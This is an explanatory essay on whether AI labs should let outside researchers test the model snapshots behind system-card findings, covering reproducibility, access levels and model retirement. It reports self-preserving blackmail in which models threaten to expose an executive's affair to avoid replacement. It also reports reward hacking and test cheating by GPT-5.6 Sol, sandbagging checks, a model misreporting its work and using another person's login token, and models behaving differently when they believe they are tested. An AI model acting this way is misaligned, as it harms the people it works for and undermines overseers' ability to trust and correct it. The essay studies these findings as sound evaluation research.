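# Should AI labs let outside researchers test the model snapshots behind system-card findings?

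## What a system card reports, and about which model

A system card is the report that an AI company publishes with a new model, describing the tests its staff ran, the risks they looked for and the safeguards they added. Google calls its version a model card. Some run past 200 pages. Besides dangerous skills, the cards may cover episodes in which a model misreported its own work or used another person's login token to finish a job. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also includes a chapter on whether the model might have a welfare that deserves protection.

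Companies do most of this testing themselves and use the results to justify releasing the model. They run some of the tests on versions that the public never gets. An outside researcher who doubts a finding or wants to build on it must therefore first find out which version the company tested.

### From snapshot to release version

Engineers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, then adjust it over many further rounds so that it answers helpfully and refuses harmful requests. Its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, change throughout this process. Along the way, engineers save copies of the model, called snapshots (some labs say checkpoints). The release version, which customers get, may behave differently from every snapshot before it.

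Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February, states that every result refers to the final snapshot, the one the public can use, unless the text specifies otherwise. The tests of the most dangerous capabilities are an exception. To follow how these capabilities developed, staff tested several snapshots that had gone through broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without the training that makes a model refuse, and the final release candidate. No snapshot was strongest at everything. Some did better on tests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, others on hacking or working autonomously. To be cautious, Anthropic counted every score that any snapshot achieved, so many of the dangerous-capability figures come from whichever snapshot did best.

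Labs make helpful-only versions because a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. If a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it is unwilling or unable. Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 5 separated the two when it reported tests of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed to run one autonomously, and the fully trained model refused to take part. An outsider with an ordinary account can check the refusal but not the skill. A lower score on the public model would not show that Anthropic had exaggerated, since the published figure may belong to a different version.

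Tests for misbehavior also used different versions of the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to fit the final model as well. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, got one early checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26. It saw no egregious misconduct, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card's description of Anthropic's search for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Staff drew 1,000 transcripts at random from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot, and had another Claude model grade them, so nobody could reproduce a figure from that mixture with the release version alone.

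### Rerun, replication and the model people use

"Checking a finding" can mean several things. A rerun repeats the test on the same snapshot with the same materials. A replication tests the same claim independently, perhaps with new prompts or on another model. A third kind of check tests whether the result holds for the release version. A finding can pass one of these checks and fail another.

The Opus 4.6 card gives an example of how a snapshot can differ from the final model. In 2024, researchers published an experiment in which a fictional company, Jones Foods, instructed Claude to play down animal welfare. When Anthropic's staff asked an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 about animal welfare in the format of that experiment, its reasoning sometimes referred to the Jones Foods instructions, though nobody had given it any. It decided not to follow them. Anthropic prints the prompt and reports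 that it no longer triggers the hallucination in the final model, even though staff applied no fix aimed at the problem.

An outsider who gives the public model that prompt will probably see nothing unusual, which agrees with what Anthropic reports about the release version. That result is no evidence about the early snapshot, and outsiders can't rerun the test on the snapshot without access to it. They can attempt a replication without it, though. Anthropic believes that earlier Claude models hallucinated the scenario because their training data included transcripts from the 2024 experiment, and a researcher could test that explanation by training another model on the same transcripts.

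Testing the release version is almost useless for checking some findings. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes showed what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one geometry problem the answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48 when the correct area was 24. The model repeatedly worked out 24 but wrote 48 each time, and its reasoning became more and more frantic. Anthropic treats this as relevant to welfare, partly because internal signals associated with panic and frustration were active in such episodes. It did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to arise often outside training. Anyone interpreting the episode therefore has to rely on Anthropic's record of it.

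Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check* that even when a lab tests the right version, no outsider can confirm that the tested system is the one they are using, or that a published transcript is complete. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, compares this with operating systems, where each component normally carries a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

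### What machine learning expects of a result

Academic machine learning has stricter reproducibility norms, at least formally. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 that raised expectations about sharing code and data. Three other big conferences, ICML, ICLR and ACL, then adopted it. In the best case, a paper comes with its code, the trained weights and a fixed set of test questions, so an outsider can rerun the test and check whether they get the same result.

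Well before the current run of system cards, researchers were complaining about the difficulty of studying closed models, which people can reach only through a company's product or interface. The company can change a model without changing its name, or retire it, and researchers can then no longer run the model that a published result describes. They also can't search the training data to check whether it contained the test questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed this overlap between training data and test questions.

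In a May 2026 paper, Vishwarupe and colleagues say they think published evidence is weakest for the claims that matter most, a pattern they call an "evidential inversion". An image-recognition result typically comes with code, weights and a test set, and the questions in a knowledge benchmark are often public. For a claim that a model refuses harmful prompts, readers usually get a summary statistic. A finding that a model gives no real help with weapons tends to be reported in prose without a protocol, and a conclusion that a model poses low systemic risk has, in their judgment, almost no method that a reader can trace. Claims further down this list are less like descriptions (the model scored this much) and more like verdicts (the model is safe enough).

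Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by outside bodies. But key parts of the risk report were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims. The authors chose this case because it was the most cooperative disclosure they could find.

Their remedy has three tiers:

- **Public.** The authors release prompts, code, scoring rules and the identifier of the checkpoint, enough for a stranger to rerun the test. The claim then gets full ordinary support.
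- **Controlled.** If publication would create a material risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material. The public gets a summary and the reasons for any redactions, and the claim counts as strong but qualified.
- **Restricted.** If even confidential review is not feasible, as with some live tests of help with weapons, the authors must explain why and shrink the claim to fit.

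The authors call that last rule "right-scaling". Under it, a company that cannot show anyone its bioweapons test could still write that its staff ran the test and saw nothing alarming, but it could not conclude that the model falls below a danger threshold or that the evidence supports release.

Authors would also have to attach a scope statement saying whether they tested a training checkpoint, a launch checkpoint, a version with refusals relaxed, a stand-in or the production system. The Opus 4.6 card, for example, would have to name the snapshot behind each score that it now takes from whichever snapshot did best. Scope statements would also help readers compare labs. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to compare the September releases and found that labs reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings.

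NeurIPS can reject a paper, but it has no say over a system card that a company puts on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that labs want the prestige of peer review, and that their proposal covers exactly the claims for which authors seek it. That is consistent, but it leaves out the claims that justify a release, which appear in the card whether or not a paper follows. The proposal is also modest in scale, with a pilot panel handling at most five papers per conference cycle.

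The inversion needs some discounting because the authors' ratings are judgments about types of claim, not counts of papers or cards. Caution also explains part of the pattern, since the gravest claims often involve the most hazardous test materials, and nobody should post a working set of bioweapons prompts. Caution about prompts explains much less about findings like answer thrashing or the Jones Foods hallucination. Those prompts are harmless, and Anthropic printed the Jones Foods one, but outsiders don't have the snapshot.

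Readers can right-scale a system card's claims without a conference to enforce it. They can treat any claim that no outsider has been able to review as the company's testimony, and weigh it by the company's record. Anthropic's record includes corrections. In the month after it launched Opus 4.6, it slightly lowered several of the model's benchmark scores because a better detector had caught the model cheating on a few more problems, and it logged each change at the front of the card.

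### Late, thin and borrowed evidence

Several groups have tried to measure how much companies disclose. Wan and colleagues gave their 13 companies an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fell in a middle group that averaged 36. The two years' averages are not fully comparable, because the team revised its indicators and added companies. Many of the points also concern training data, computing power and how people use the models. More relevant to system cards, the team found that companies ran plenty of evaluations but often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models behind the scores, among them Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, all older than the Opus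 4.6 card.

Companies promise even less for the future. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic scored highest on letting third parties replicate capability evaluations, with 50%, followed by OpenAI with 25%, and both had left the matter to their own discretion. All 12 companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. These scores rate written policies, and a company may do more in practice than it has promised. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which also looks at practice, gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing in July, the best mark in that category. But a company can be fairly open about its own results without giving others the means to check them, and the index noted that safety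 frameworks across the leading companies sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

In 2025 the complaints were mostly about cards that were late or missing. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without one. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune called it "meager" and suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or was withholding the results until full release. xAI released Grok 4 that July without publishing any safety testing and did not answer questions from Fortune (2025). Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI.

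In the best-documented disputes of early 2026, the companies had published cards, and the argument was over what the cards covered. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treats the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to get that label, but adds that the company has no definitive evidence that the model reaches the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's own framework then required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's side at more length. OpenAI says the safeguards apply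 only to a model that can also work autonomously over long stretches, an ability it says it has no robust way to measure. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, but part of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own card, where the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard.

The other February case concerns which model Google tested. On February 12 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a hard puzzle benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material gain in performance. According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests and found no reason to prevent a launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini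 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The timing and the jump in scores make that plausible, but nobody outside Google could confirm it because users could not see which model was answering them.

Google sometimes openly uses evidence from one model to assess another. Its *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* bases the assessment of the gravest risks from a live translation model on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the ground that the translation model is less capable. This is a fair argument about the most harm a model could do, if the comparison of capabilities is sound. The argument is much weaker for misbehavior, because a less capable model can still deceive its users or ignore their instructions, and finding out whether it does requires testing that model.

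## Repeating a finding with a public model

An outside researcher without access to the snapshot can still run the same test on the released model through an ordinary paid account. However, companies' terms of service often forbid the inputs that safety tests need.

### Permission to test

A researcher who breaks those terms can lose the account and, in principle, face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist without warning or explanation while he was documenting what he called its "visual plagiarism problem".

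The 23 authors released the paper with an open letter, which more than 350 people signed. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) names the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, the journalist Julia Angwin and the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake among the signers. The letter asked the big AI companies for a safe harbor, meaning a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules.

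Under the legal half of the promise, a company would treat good-faith testing as authorized under the main US anti-hacking law and would make no copyright claim against researchers for getting around its technical protections. Under the technical half, it would try not to penalize researchers' accounts, would offer a transparent appeal, and would reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promise would not protect anyone from criminal charges, which a company cannot waive.

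Before the letter came out, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its protection for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic protected only people who reported traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. Both also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which Longpre and colleagues considered the most important thing to change. Inflection and Midjourney offered no safe harbor.

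Little followed that year. In July 2023, leading AI companies had pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the pledge. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) surveyed six developers in August 2024 and concluded that legal risk might still deter research despite the existing safe harbors. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, by people who wrote the letter, complained that company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

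The promises the letter asked for are voluntary, so a researcher in 2026 still depends on the current wording of each lab's policy. The researcher's risk also depends on the test. The terms prohibit jailbreaking a model to get weapons instructions, but the blackmail test described below asks the model for nothing harmful, and Anthropic has invited others to repeat it. A safe harbor protects only people who already have a model to test, and the 2024 proposal covered released systems, so it would not give anyone access to a snapshot.

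### The blackmail finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one test in its system card, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Testers gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but sharing Opus 4's values.

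Someone checking that figure from the card alone would lack the full prompt, the number of runs and the name of the snapshot, which the passage calls only "Claude Opus 4". The card labels other results, including Apollo Research's, as coming from an early snapshot, so this one probably comes from the final model. The same chapter describes extreme actions in the final model as rare and difficult to elicit. That is compatible with the 84% figure only because staff built the scenario to leave the model two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement.

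In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several companies, and Anthropic released the code. Each model played "Alex", an email agent at a fictional firm, which learned that a new executive would shut it down that day. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, a goal the firm was abandoning. Staff ran each model 100 times and used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and some text matching to classify the transcripts.

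Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick did not attempt it with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after a small addition to the prompt. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* gives a range of 65% to 96% for "leading" models, which leaves out the five models with the lowest rates. No model attempted blackmail when the scenario included neither the threat of replacement nor the conflict over goals.

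When staff removed only the conflict and kept the threat, Opus 4's rate fell to 86% and GPT-4.1's fell from 80% to zero. The 86% is the closest match to the system card's 84%, because in both cases the replacement shared the model's aims. The 96% in VentureBeat's headline comes from a different prompt.

In another variant, staff added a notice telling Opus 4 to first work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real in 21.4%, wrote that it was a test in 64.8%, and did not commit itself in the rest. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

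| What Opus 4 was told | Blackmail rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| System card: replacement shares its values | 84% | not stated |
| June study: replacement, same goals | 86% | 100 |
| June study: replacement, conflicting goals | 96% | 100 |
| The same, plus an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% | 100 |
| June study: notice added, model wrote "real" | 55.1% | about 107 |
| June study: notice added, model wrote "test" | 6.5% | about 324 |

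The main objection to the test is that it is contrived, and *Agentic Misalignment* itself supplies most of the evidence. The researchers planted hints that persuasion had already failed and that the rest of the board was out of reach. They also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking companies. Anthropic also concedes that mentioning the affair right beside the shutdown may have nudged models into using it. An outside write-up, *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, puts the forced choice in its title.

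Anthropic replies that the point was to learn whether such behavior is possible before AI agents gain more power, and that it knows of no real case. That is a sound defense of the experiment, but it also means that 84% and 96% are not forecasts for ordinary use. The company also suggests that realistic scenarios might produce even more blackmail, since Opus 4 misbehaved more when it wrote that the situation was real. This argument is weaker. Staff sorted the runs by what the model had written rather than assigning it a belief, so something else in a run could have led the model both to call the situation real and to make the threat. Anthropic itself warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

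The study is broad, but a single company designed the prompts, ran the models and chose the grader. Much of the outside response was commentary. In *Agentic Misalignment*, for instance, Willison relayed the findings to readers of his blog. Commentators can spot flaws in the study's design, but outsiders would have to rerun it to find errors in its counts.

### What a different rate would show

Here is a hypothetical calculation. An outsider builds a blackmail scenario from a card's description, runs it 100 times on the public model and gets 60 blackmails, where the card reports 84%. The usual 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is

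0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096,

or about 50% to 70%. The card's figure lies far outside it. Even if the lab had also done only 100 runs, a gap of 24 points would be almost four standard errors wide, so luck is a poor explanation.

The outsider can't tell from the calculation what caused the gap. The lab may have tested a snapshot that blackmailed more than the release version does, or the model may be the same and the outsider's prompt may differ from the lab's. Either explanation is consistent with a rate of 60%. A thousand runs would narrow the interval to about 57% to 63% but wouldn't show which explanation is right. A prompt can have a large effect. In the real tests of Opus 4, adding a short set of prohibitions cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

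If an outsider's result on the public model differs from the lab's, the prompt's wording or the model version could explain it. An outsider who has the lab's prompt can measure the effect of the wording by running both prompts on the public model. Measuring the effect of the version requires access to the snapshot, because the same prompt has to be run on both models.

Released code therefore helps a great deal. If researchers use the lab's exact prompts and still get different results, the gap points to the model or the settings around it. Those settings can be hard to match. Researchers used to set a "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary between runs, but newer Claude models reject any value except the default. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that an October 2026 version of the company's programming interface removed the setting.

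Publication can also spoil a test for later models. The Jones Foods experiment caused problems with Opus 4 before it did with Opus 4.6. About 150,000 transcripts from the experiment had ended up in Opus 4's training data, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rely on tests related to that paper for Opus 4. Similarly, if a 2026 model shows a low rate of blackmail in the well-publicized blackmail scenario, the lab might have fixed the behavior, or the model's training data might have included descriptions of the test.

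### Welfare findings

The Opus 4 card also contains a pilot welfare assessment, and outsiders can repeat some parts of it much more easily than others. To measure preferences, staff gave the model pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and used options such as "Do nothing" as a neutral baseline. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% fell below the baseline, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. While the model was publicly available, anyone could have run a similar test with a new list of tasks.

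The outcome of conversations between two copies of the model also depends on the setup. Staff connected the copies with prompts like "You have complete freedom." The copies nearly always began discussing consciousness, and by 30 turns most conversations had moved on to gratitude, cosmic unity, Sanskrit or blank messages, which Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor. When staff let the copies end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, typically before reaching that stage. An outsider who copied the opening prompt but not the rule about stopping could easily get the opposite result.

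Outside researchers cannot reproduce the distress figure, because they have neither the model snapshot nor the conversations it came from. Staff used a privacy-preserving tool to screen 250,000 conversations between real users and an intermediate snapshot, and 1,382 of them (0.55%) showed signs of distress. Repeated requests for harmful or graphic content were the most common trigger, so a different group of users would have produced a different rate from the same model.

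Anthropic brought in one outside assessor for this chapter, Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare. Eleos interviewed an intermediate snapshot at length and dealt with the version problem simply, by checking its findings on the final model. The model usually said it was uncertain whether it had experiences, and it described its welfare, if it had any, as mostly positive. But small changes to the prompt could make it claim to be a person who had been hiding the truth, or dismiss the whole idea. Eleos doubted that such interviews give reliable insight into welfare. The notice for a July 2025 roundtable at NYU (2025) records that both Anthropic and Eleos had warned against taking the evidence at face value.

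Eleos later judged Claude Mythos Preview significantly less suggestible than Opus 4 on these topics, according to *Eleos AI Research*, a summary of that model's card. Steadier answers could mean that the model has a more settled view of itself, or that training has taught it what to say. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi, suspects training for Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 3* quotes him as writing that the model answers welfare questions "as if it has been trained" to do so, though he says he does not know what is going on and thinks nobody else does either. More interviews would not settle which explanation is right, since both predict the same replies.

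Outside studies have tried to address this by comparing different kinds of evidence. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares what models say they like with where they go in a virtual environment, then adds costs and rewards to see whether their choices change. A second experiment gives the models a well-being questionnaire in several wordings with the same meaning. The authors call their results "promising but nuanced". *Claude and performative uncertainty* discusses a study in which two Claude models reported experience in 0–2% of control runs, but in 100% of runs with a prompt directing their attention to themselves.

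That last result may well replicate perfectly, but replication would only show how often a model chooses a task or claims to have feelings, not whether either model experiences anything. Treating such behavior as evidence of welfare requires assuming that it tracks an inner state, and Anthropic says in the Opus 4 card that it did not train its models to report their inner states accurately. *The state of AI consciousness research* recommends treating every study in the field as weak evidence and looking for agreement between methods. One of those methods is to study the model's internals, which nobody can examine or alter through an ordinary account. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* reports that Anthropic's researchers identified 171 "emotion vectors" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model resorted to blackmail more often when they strengthened the one for desperation.

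### When the lab retires the model

All of this work depends on the public model still being available. Anthropic retired Opus 4 on June 15, 2026, about 13 months after its release and two months after announcing the date. It has now retired all seven Claude models from the blackmail study, including Sonnet 3.7, which classified the transcripts. The release version of Opus 4.6 should stay available until at least February 5, 2027. Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retirement.

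Cloud companies that resell the models sometimes keep them available longer than the labs do. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.1* lists January 8, 2027 as the model's last day on Amazon's service, five months after Anthropic withdrew it. *Claude Opus 4*, a page on a personal tracking site, still listed Opus 4 on Amazon's and Google's clouds in September 2026, so researchers may still be able to rerun a test there.

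In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and every model it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The text does not mention training snapshots. A snapshot that staff used heavily might qualify, but one that they only tested for a system card probably would not, in which case the commitment would not stop Anthropic from deleting it. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz objected to the time limit and suggested arranging for others to take over the weights if the company fails.

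Anthropic's promise to store models gives researchers no right to use them. The company says the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number. It has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic keeps that model available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request, but does not promise the same for other models. *Economics of Claude 3 inference* accepts that the operational problem is real but argues there are other ways to solve it.

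Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that most of the six developers they surveyed fell short on labelling versions clearly or keeping models stable, which made research harder to reproduce. OpenAI gives notice before it withdraws a model, with exceptions for safety or compliance, and AWS follows OpenAI's schedule for GPT-6.1 Sol instead of guaranteeing a minimum period of its own. With notice, researchers know how long they have to finish, but the model may be gone by the time someone doubts their result. Companies that publish a model's weights can't take back copies already downloaded. Of the 16 models in the blackmail study, outsiders can plan to rerun only DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick in ten years.

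## What access a full check needs, and the labs' objections

Anyone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 can repeat the blackmail test on it, inspect and alter its internal calculations, or train it further. With a closed model, a checker gets only what the company's interface returns, usually text, and this limit matters more for some findings than for others.

### What each depth of access can establish

With black-box access, a checker sends prompts and reads the replies, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. This lets the checker measure how often a model does something in a given scenario. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each next word or word fragment. It may also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on the checker's own examples. With white-box access, a checker can see and change everything inside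 the model, including its activations, which are the numbers its layers compute. The checker can therefore test what causes a behavior, as Anthropic's staff did with the "desperation" signal in Sonnet 4.5.

Internal signals such as log-probabilities can greatly reduce the sampling a checker needs. Suppose a model gives a certain one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. A checker who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. A checker with log-probabilities could read the 0.1% figure from a single run. This doesn't work for blackmail, because a model can word a threat in countless ways. The checker still has to run the scenario many times and read the results.

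*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues, argues against relying on outputs alone. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on their skill at drawing a behavior out. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behavior). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, cites later studies in which tampering with a model's internals exposed harmful behavior that prompting had missed. Casper also co-wrote that paper, and the evidence comes mostly from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

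The argument is strongest against claims that something is absent. Anthropic's staff looked for sandbagging in 1,000 Opus 4.6 transcripts, but a model that hides an ability well leaves little evidence in a transcript. A claim that a model gives no real help with weapons has the same weakness. Someone who sees only text cannot check claims about internal signals, such as the panic-related ones during answer thrashing.

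Casper's argument hardly affects positive findings about behavior. A checker with the right model version and prompts can confirm from the outputs a blackmail rate, refusal rates on a fixed list of requests, or the results of the welfare test in which the model chose between tasks.

### From a research interface to access levels

Structured access is a compromise in which outsiders use a model through a controlled interface or at a secure site while the lab keeps the weights. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Some researchers had dropped projects because they lacked access. Ordinary sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time because those evaluations measured behavior. Research into why a model behaves as it does often required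 inspecting and changing its internals.

Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API", a special interface for trusted researchers. It would identify the model in use, show the raw scores behind each word choice, permit fine-tuning and keep old versions available. They include training snapshots in their full catalogue of access but not in their list of core features. The closest core feature is access to "model families", related models that differ in size or fine-tuning.

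Charnock and colleagues add that a checker with a good interface may still lack time or information about the model. They combine interface, information and time into access levels, AL1 to AL3. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, but the levels also fit other findings in system cards.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | A finding it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
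| AL1 | Black-box, including snapshots, helpful-only versions and written reasoning | System prompt, list of safeguards, brief statements about the lab's own tests | At least 20 business days | A blackmail rate |
| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning and safety-filter responses | Adds detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | A claim about internal states, if the lab also shows activations |
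| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and gradients | Adds details of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A claim about training |

Even the lowest level, AL1, includes snapshots. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice, so on their reading a request to query an early snapshot is modest. But AL1 would not be enough to rerun the blackmail test, because the lab would not have to hand over its detailed methods (AL2) or its transcripts (AL3). Charnock and colleagues point out that companies can mix levels, so a lab could give someone checking the blackmail rate AL1 access to the model along with the methods and transcripts.

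Claims about internal states are harder to place in this scheme, because the paper's taxonomy counts viewing activations as grey-box access but its list for AL2 leaves them out. To check the report of panic-related signals, an evaluator would need the training snapshot's activations and Anthropic's method for deciding that a signal represents panic. Showing that the signal caused the frantic reasoning, rather than just accompanying it, would take white-box access.

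Even white-box access would not settle a claim about training, such as Anthropic's explanation of the Jones Foods hallucination, because nobody can recover a list of training documents from a model's weights. An evaluator would have to search the training data for the transcripts, and Charnock and colleagues include such searches in their fullest form of disclosure.

Time was often the scarcest of the three. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, evaluators can usually only run existing tests and find obvious problems. But if they have longer, the lab may keep training the model while they work, and their results may be for a version that nobody will use.

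### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR generous black-box access, providing the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a risk questionnaire.

METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

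| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust, but they all come from the same model and data. An outsider with perfect access to the model but no scoring rule could get a result 24 times METR's standard one and wrongly conclude that METR had understated the model's ability. The outsider would also need the transcripts, because a list of passes and fails does not show which passes involved cheating. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a rerun also requires the original prompts and tasks.

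Some of METR's conclusions rest on information from OpenAI. METR praises the company for not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. An evaluator cannot confirm by sending prompts that OpenAI avoided this training. METR was also reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported bad behavior, but warns that a successor that seems better behaved might have learned to evade the monitoring. It says traditional testing before release cannot rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

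METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would only look for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's openness about these terms makes its report more credible, but if a lab used such a right to block a finding, the public might never learn of it.

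### The case for refusing access

Charnock and colleagues favor wider access, but they also give reasons a company might refuse it. The most serious is that the weights could be stolen. A thief could keep the model permanently, train away its refusals, and pass it on to anyone. A skilled evaluator with access to activations and gradients (which show how changing each weight would affect the output) might reconstruct parts of a model, or possibly its weights, without access to the weights file.

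The usual remedy is to keep the weights on the lab's servers and let evaluators work through an interface, or to bring the evaluators to a secure site. This prevents simple copying, but someone could still learn about the model from its answers. Researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its architecture. A lab could limit the number of queries, but that would also limit the research. Charnock and colleagues think that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks, but a company with billions invested in its models may not want to test that judgment. Tools such as secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments in which neither side sees the other's secrets, offer more protection, but Charnock and colleagues concede that they are still too slow and cumbersome for large-scale use.

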